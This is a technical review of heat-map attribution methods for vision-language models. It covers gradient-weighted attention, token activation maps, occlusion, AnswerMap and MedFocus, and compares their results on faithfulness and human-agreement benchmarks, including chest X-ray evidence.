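Several other methods produce the same kind of heat map as attention. Gradient-weighted attention multiplies each attention weight by its effect on the output, while token activation maps use the image tokens' vectors and ignore attention. Occlusion and AnswerMap need only the output tokens' probabilities, so they also work on closed models that return those probabilities.

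### Gradient-weighted attention

The standard version comes from Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*. For a model that processes image and text in one sequence, it works as follows:

1. Run the model and keep every head's attention table $A^h$.
2. Choose an output word and run a backward pass to get the gradient $\nabla A^h$, the rate at which the word's score rises with each attention weight.
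3. Multiply each weight by its gradient, set negative products to zero and average over the layer's $H$ heads.
4. Start with the identity matrix $R=I$ and update it layer by layer. The map is the row of $R$ for the position that predicts the word, restricted to the image columns.

$$\bar A=\frac1H\sum_{h=1}^{H}\max\left(0,\nabla A^h\odot A^h\right),\qquad R\leftarrow R+\bar A R$$

The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. Like rollout, the method follows routes through several layers, but it counts only links that raise the word's score.

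The gradient for the weight on token $j$ equals $v_j\cdot g$, where $v_j$ is the token's value vector and $g$ is the gradient of the score with respect to the head's output. A sink with a value vector close to zero therefore nearly disappears from the map. Suppose a head puts 0.30 of its attention on a sink with a gradient of 0.1, and 0.05 on the bus number with a gradient of 4. Multiplying attention by gradient gives 0.03 for the sink and 0.20 for the bus number, so the bus number is now brighter than the sink.

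Chefer and colleagues tested the method on small models. LXMERT, a visual question answering model, kept most of its accuracy even after they removed more than 80 percent of the image tokens, starting with the least relevant.

The method works less well on deeper models. When *GLIMPSE* applied it to Qwen2.5-VL-32B, using all layers gave worse maps than raw attention, while using only the last 12 gave better ones. *GLIMPSE*'s own method keeps all layers but weights them by gradient size and depth. It then averages the maps of all the words in a response, giving more weight to words that the model predicted with high confidence and that relate to the prompt.

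The table compares the maps with where people looked, and with how the response's likelihood changed when the researcher removed the top 15 percent of patches or restored them to a blurred image. The human-agreement score is the map's value at the places people looked at most, in standard deviations above the map's mean. The removal and restoration scores are the average share of the response's likelihood that remained after removal or returned after restoration, where 0 is the level for the blurred image and 1 is the level for the full image.

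| Method | Agreement with people | Removal (lower is better) | Restoration (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention, all layers | 0.49 | 0.81 | 0.12 |
| Rollout | −0.08 | 0.95 | 0.03 |
| Gradient-weighted, all layers | −0.21 | 0.94 | 0.12 |
| Gradient-weighted, last 12 layers | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.17 |
| GLIMPSE | 1.01 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| Map of where people looked | – | 0.71 | 0.34 |

Most of GLIMPSE's advantage depends on the depth weighting. Without it, agreement with people fell to −0.21. The depth weight grows by 22 percent per layer, so in a 64-layer model the last 12 layers account for about 91 percent of the total depth weight. GLIMPSE therefore comes close to selecting late layers, which fits the earlier finding that this model's attention is most accurate in layers 49 to 56.

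The human maps scored best on the removal and restoration tests, although they contain no information about the model. A good score on these tests therefore shows that a map highlights useful evidence, but not that it reflects how the model computed its answer.

Gradient-weighted attention requires the model's files, extra memory for gradients, and running the model in the slower mode that keeps attention weights. Finding the evidence for one word takes one forward pass and one backward pass. GLIMPSE takes one backward pass per generated token, so a 100-token response requires 100 backward passes.

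### Token activation maps

The method of Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Token Activation Map to Visually Explain Multimodal LLMs*, known as TAM, needs neither gradients nor attention weights. It takes the vector $f_i$ of each image token after the last layer and multiplies it by the weights $w_t$ that the model uses to score the word $t$:

$$A_i=\max(0,f_i\cdot w_t)$$

The raw map for a word often contains traces of earlier words. In one example, the map for "fork" also highlighted the plate, which the caption had already mentioned. TAM therefore averages the maps of the prompt and the earlier answer words, giving more weight to words related to the current one. It scales this average to match the current map as closely as possible, then subtracts it from that map. Finally, a filter replaces each value with a weighted average of its three-by-three neighborhood, giving the most weight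 to values near the median.

On 5,000 captioned COCO photographs, TAM's maps for Qwen2-VL-2B overlapped the named objects by 27.4 percent. Without the subtraction and filter, they scored 21.2 percent, while raw attention scored 8.2 and rollout 5.7. Li and colleagues also added the subtraction and filter to four other methods, all of which improved, but they don't report trying this with attention. Attention may have scored lower partly because of noise that the filter would have removed.

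The final vectors of the image tokens have no effect on the answer. In a decoder, text tokens attend to the image tokens' keys and values inside each layer, and no later layer uses the final vectors. TAM can therefore show which image tokens hold content related to "fork," but not whether the model used that content when it generated the word.

Li and colleagues chose to measure overlap rather than faithfulness. They argue that hiding part of an image changes the generated text, which leaves no fixed response to compare. GLIMPSE avoids this problem by giving the model its original response and measuring how likely each word remains when part of the image is hidden.

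TAM's main practical advantage is that it works with fast attention kernels and needs only the forward pass that produced the answer. But it requires access to the model's final vectors and output weights, so it can't run through an ordinary API.

### Occlusion

Occlusion works like a deletion test applied to each part of the image in turn. The researcher divides the image into cells, covers one, repeats the question and records the drop in the probability of the original answer as that cell's value. An 8-by-8 grid takes 65 runs, one for the full image and one for each cell.

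Covering one cell at a time measures dependence directly, but the map can miss evidence that appears twice in the picture. RISE, a related method, covers many random parts at once and averages the results, which takes 4,000 to 8,000 runs per map according to *AnswerMap*.

### Yes-or-no questions about strips of the image

AnswerMap gets a grid of the same size from 16 runs. The researcher cuts the image into eight horizontal and eight vertical strips and shows the model each strip alone. The prompt asks whether the thing in question is present in the strip. The value of a cell is the probability of "yes" for its row multiplied by the probability for its column:

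$$M_{ij}=p_i^{\text{row}}\,p_j^{\text{col}}$$

If the fifth row gets 0.9 and the third column gets 0.8, the cell where they cross gets 0.72. If the first row gets 0.05, its cell in that column gets 0.04.

The multiplication creates false spots when an image contains two matching objects. If one bus is at the top left and another is at the bottom right, the empty top right and bottom left also light up, because their rows and columns each contain a bus.

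More strips don't necessarily give a better map, because a very thin strip may be unrecognizable. On 296 examples, agreement with the model's own pointing was 1.14 standard deviations above the map's mean with eight strips each way, but 0.22 with 40 strips each way. Combining a 3-by-3 map with a 5-by-5 map gave 1.50 and took 16 runs, the same number as the eight-strip map.

The method requires access only to the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the first answer token. The researchers used it on the closed model GPT-6-sol through its API. On Qwen3-VL-4B, it took 0.41 seconds to produce a map, compared with 1.80 seconds for occlusion, 0.18 for gradient-weighted attention and 0.07 for attention from one layer.

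### The AnswerMap study

*AnswerMap* compares these methods in two tests, mainly on Qwen3-VL-4B. In the agreement test, the model points to a described object, and a good map should be bright at that point. The score is the AUC for ranking the cell containing that point above a random cell. The deletion test, described earlier, hides the eight brightest of 64 cells.

| Method | Agreement AUC, RefCOCOg | TextVQA answers changed | GQA answers changed |
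|---|---|---|---|
| AnswerMap | 0.82 | 53.4% | 22.4% |
| Occlusion | 0.65 | 48.8% | 18.2% |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 0.66 | 36.8% | 17.1% |
| TAM | 0.69 | 33.2% | 8.8% |
| Attention, "best" layer | 0.38 | 18.8% | 3.0% |
| Attention, last layer | 0.46 | 18.3% | 4.2% |
| Rollout | 0.46 | 9.5% | 3.4% |
| Random | 0.49 | 8.2% | 4.5% |

TAM needs a generated word, so its agreement score comes from a separate run in which the model named the object.

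AnswerMap's lead over occlusion on the deletion test mostly disappears in other models. On TextVQA, the gap was 0.8 points in both Qwen3-VL-8B and Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, and 0.4 in InternVL3.5-8B. In these models, AnswerMap still needs less compute than occlusion and agrees better with pointing. Attention did much better in Qwen3-VL-8B, but its agreement AUC of 0.63 was still below AnswerMap's 0.82.

The tests favor AnswerMap to different degrees. Pointing to an object and saying whether a strip contains it are two versions of the same task, so their agreement is unsurprising. Qwen3-VL-4B also pointed inside the correct box for 94.5 percent of the RefCOCOg descriptions, which makes the agreement test nearly a test of localization. The deletion test is more informative because it uses separate questions and measures the answers to them.

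Even a map that passes the deletion test can be wrong about how the model reached a particular answer. AnswerMap's strips show where the model can recognize the evidence in runs separate from the one that produced the answer. If the model copied the bus number from the user's message, the map may still highlight the number in the picture. The paper says reliance on the image is guaranteed by construction, but this guarantee applies to locations computed from the map, not to the model's ordinary answers.

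Lost evidence also doesn't explain all of the changed answers. Hiding AnswerMap's region changed 22 percent of the answers to TextVQA questions that the model still answered correctly with the whole image removed, compared with 2.4 percent for a random region. The rest of the image may have suggested a different answer.

Adding a close-up of AnswerMap's region corrected 21 of 42 wrong TextVQA answers but made about 17 correct ones wrong, so accuracy rose only from 91.6 to 92.4 percent. The map's highest value was more useful for detecting hallucinated objects, separating them from real ones with an AUROC of 0.83 among 4,006 "yes" answers on POPE. Hidden-state probes did better on POPE in two older models, but they need labelled answers for training.

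### Which attention maps the study tested

*AnswerMap* used single layers and rollout as its attention baselines, without removing attention sinks. It tried head selection only by choosing localization heads separately for each example, which performed no better than noise. Kang and colleagues had already found that this works much worse than choosing a fixed set of heads over many examples, which *AnswerMap* did not do.

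The label "best layer" is misleading too. Layer 15, the chosen layer, had a lower agreement AUC than the last layer, but its map's average position correlated better with the point (0.22, compared with −0.04 for the last layer). The researchers probably chose the layer by that correlation, so a different layer might have had a higher AUC.

Sinks can't account for an AUC of 0.38, though they have been blamed for attention's poor results. If each sink receives at least 100 times an even share of the attention, at most 1 percent of image tokens can be sinks, and removing them would raise the AUC by only about 0.01. An AUC of 0.38 means that, on average, 62 percent of the map received more attention than the pointed location. A broader bias must be involved, perhaps including the pull toward the border. Dividing the map by one from a generic prompt could correct such a bias.

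Attention sinks are a better explanation for the deletion results, because a few of them could fill most of the eight covered cells. In the earlier key-edit experiments on this model, weakening the sinks often shifted the highest attention to a token on the target.

The study is therefore good evidence against using raw attention from one layer, even one chosen with some care. It does not show how maps from selected heads, with sinks and other question-independent attention removed, would compare with AnswerMap or occlusion.

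### X-rays with verified evidence

*Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (Xiong, Jin and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison on chest X-rays, using regions shown to affect the model's answer. The researchers started with questions that a model answered correctly and boxes that experts had drawn around the finding. They kept a question only if the answer changed when they removed the finding with an image editor and stayed the same when they edited the rest of the picture. This left 1,880 cases with direct answers across six models, including Qwen2.5-VL, Gemma 3 and MedGemma.

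Gradient-weighted attention had the best overlap among existing methods on two of the three datasets, but its boxes scored as boxes around the whole picture would. They covered virtually all of the evidence, and their precision equaled their overlap score. The step that turned maps into boxes may be partly responsible. The method's precision is a useful baseline for the other methods because it equals the average share of the picture that the evidence occupies.

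| Share of the highlighted area on verified evidence | ImaGenome | VinDr-CXR | PadChest-GR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practically the whole picture (gradient-weighted attention) | 39% | 8% | 23% |
| Attention head | 48% | 11% | 31% |
| Rollout | 13% | 2% | 9% |
| Occlusion | 60% | 22% | 44% |
| MedFocus | 65% | 16% | 41% |

Attention from heads was 1.2 to 1.4 times as precise as highlighting everything, and occlusion was 1.5 to 2.9 times as precise. Rollout was worse than highlighting everything on all three datasets.

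MedFocus is Xiong and colleagues' own method, a form of occlusion that hides whole anatomical regions such as the heart or a lung. It runs the model once per region or group of regions and measures how much less likely the original response becomes. Because it hides larger pieces, it found 73 to 80 percent of the evidence, while occlusion with small square cells found 37 to 44 percent. MedFocus had the best overlap on all three datasets, although the small cells were more precise on two of them. It takes its list of regions from ImaGenome, one of the three test datasets, which may help it there.

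### A benchmark of image and text together

Rollout did poorly in all these comparisons, but it came close to first in *Measuring Cross-Modal Synergy* (Ky, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2026). The paper tested eight methods on LLaVA-1.5-7B, Qwen2.5-VL-3B and a 2-billion-parameter InternVL model, using three sets of questions. Its score measures whether a method finds image patches and question words that matter in combination.

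Let $I'$ be the image without its highest-ranked patches, $T'$ the question without its highest-ranked words, and $f$ the probability of the original answer. The score for removal is

$$S=f(I',T')-f(I',T)-f(I,T')+f(I,T)$$

Suppose the probability of "29" is 0.9 with everything visible, 0.1 without the bus number, 0.2 without the key words and 0.1 without either. Then $S$ is 0.7, because the model needed both. If the text alone is enough to answer the question, the probability stays at 0.9 without the bus number, and if it falls to 0.1 whenever the key words are hidden, $S$ is zero. Ky and colleagues repeat this calculation with different amounts of the image and text removed, and again while adding patches and words to an empty input, then average the results.

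| Method | Type | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | Adapted attention-based | 0.102 |
| Rollout | Adapted attention-based | 0.101 |
| Gradient-weighted attention | Adapted attention-based | 0.099 |
| Input × gradient | General | 0.090 |
| Integrated gradients | General | 0.089 |
| GradCAM | General | 0.084 |
| LLaVA-CAM | Made for multimodal models | 0.081 |
| TAM | Made for multimodal models | 0.081 |
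| Random | – | 0.073 |

AttnLRP passes the answer's score backwards through every part of the model and divides it among the inputs. After adjusting for model, dataset and question, Ky and colleagues found that it scored 0.029 higher than a random ranking, compared with 0.008 higher for TAM and LLaVA-CAM. The differences were statistically significant but small relative to the variation between questions, where scores for the same method had a standard deviation of about 0.1. A random ranking's average score was more than 70 percent of the best method's.

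The result doesn't contradict *AnswerMap*'s finding about raw attention, because the benchmark didn't include a raw attention map. The benchmark's scores also depend partly on how methods rank the words in the question, and a heat map over the image doesn't rank words.

On separate scores for the image alone, rollout was first or close to first in LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL on every dataset, while TAM was often worse than random. In Qwen2.5-VL, every method scored within 0.008 of zero, about the same as random. Either none of them found the patches that mattered, or the test couldn't detect in that model that they had, so the benchmark offers little guidance for the Qwen family.

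Ky and colleagues argue that tests of one input type are unreliable because methods' rankings on finding image patches were unrelated to their rankings on finding question words. But a method can be good at one and bad at the other, so the two rankings need not agree. Their stronger argument is that hiding image evidence can't show that a map is good when the text alone is enough to answer the question. The synergy score addresses this problem, but it doesn't replace a deletion test, because a researcher still has to change the picture to find out which part of it an answer depended on.

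### Choosing a method

No study has compared all these methods with attention from well-chosen heads after sink removal, so the table is based on what each method measures as well as on the results. A map from any of these methods needs a deletion test before it can support a claim about what the model's answer depends on.

| Purpose | Access | Method | Model runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a described object | Probabilities of output tokens | AnswerMap | 16 for an 8-by-8 grid |
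| Find a described object | Model's files and example pictures | Attention from selected heads, with sinks removed | 1, after selecting the heads |
| Find what an answer depended on | Text output only | Hide a few large regions and count changed answers | 1 per region, or more if answers vary |
| Find what an answer depended on | Probabilities of output tokens | Occlusion | 65 for an 8-by-8 grid |
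| Compare known parts, such as organs | Probabilities of the original response, and outlines of the parts | Hide each part, as in MedFocus | 1 per part, plus 1 for the full image |
| Explain one generated word | Model's files, including gradients | WISH, or gradient-weighted attention from late layers | 1 forward and 1 backward |
| Explain a long response | Model's files, including gradients | GLIMPSE | 1 forward, and 1 backward per token |
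| See which image tokens hold content related to a word | Final vectors and output weights | TAM | 1 |
| Flag hallucinated objects | Probabilities of output tokens | Highest value in AnswerMap | 16 |
| Warn of wrong answers | Hidden states and labelled answers | Hidden-state probe | 1, after training the probe |
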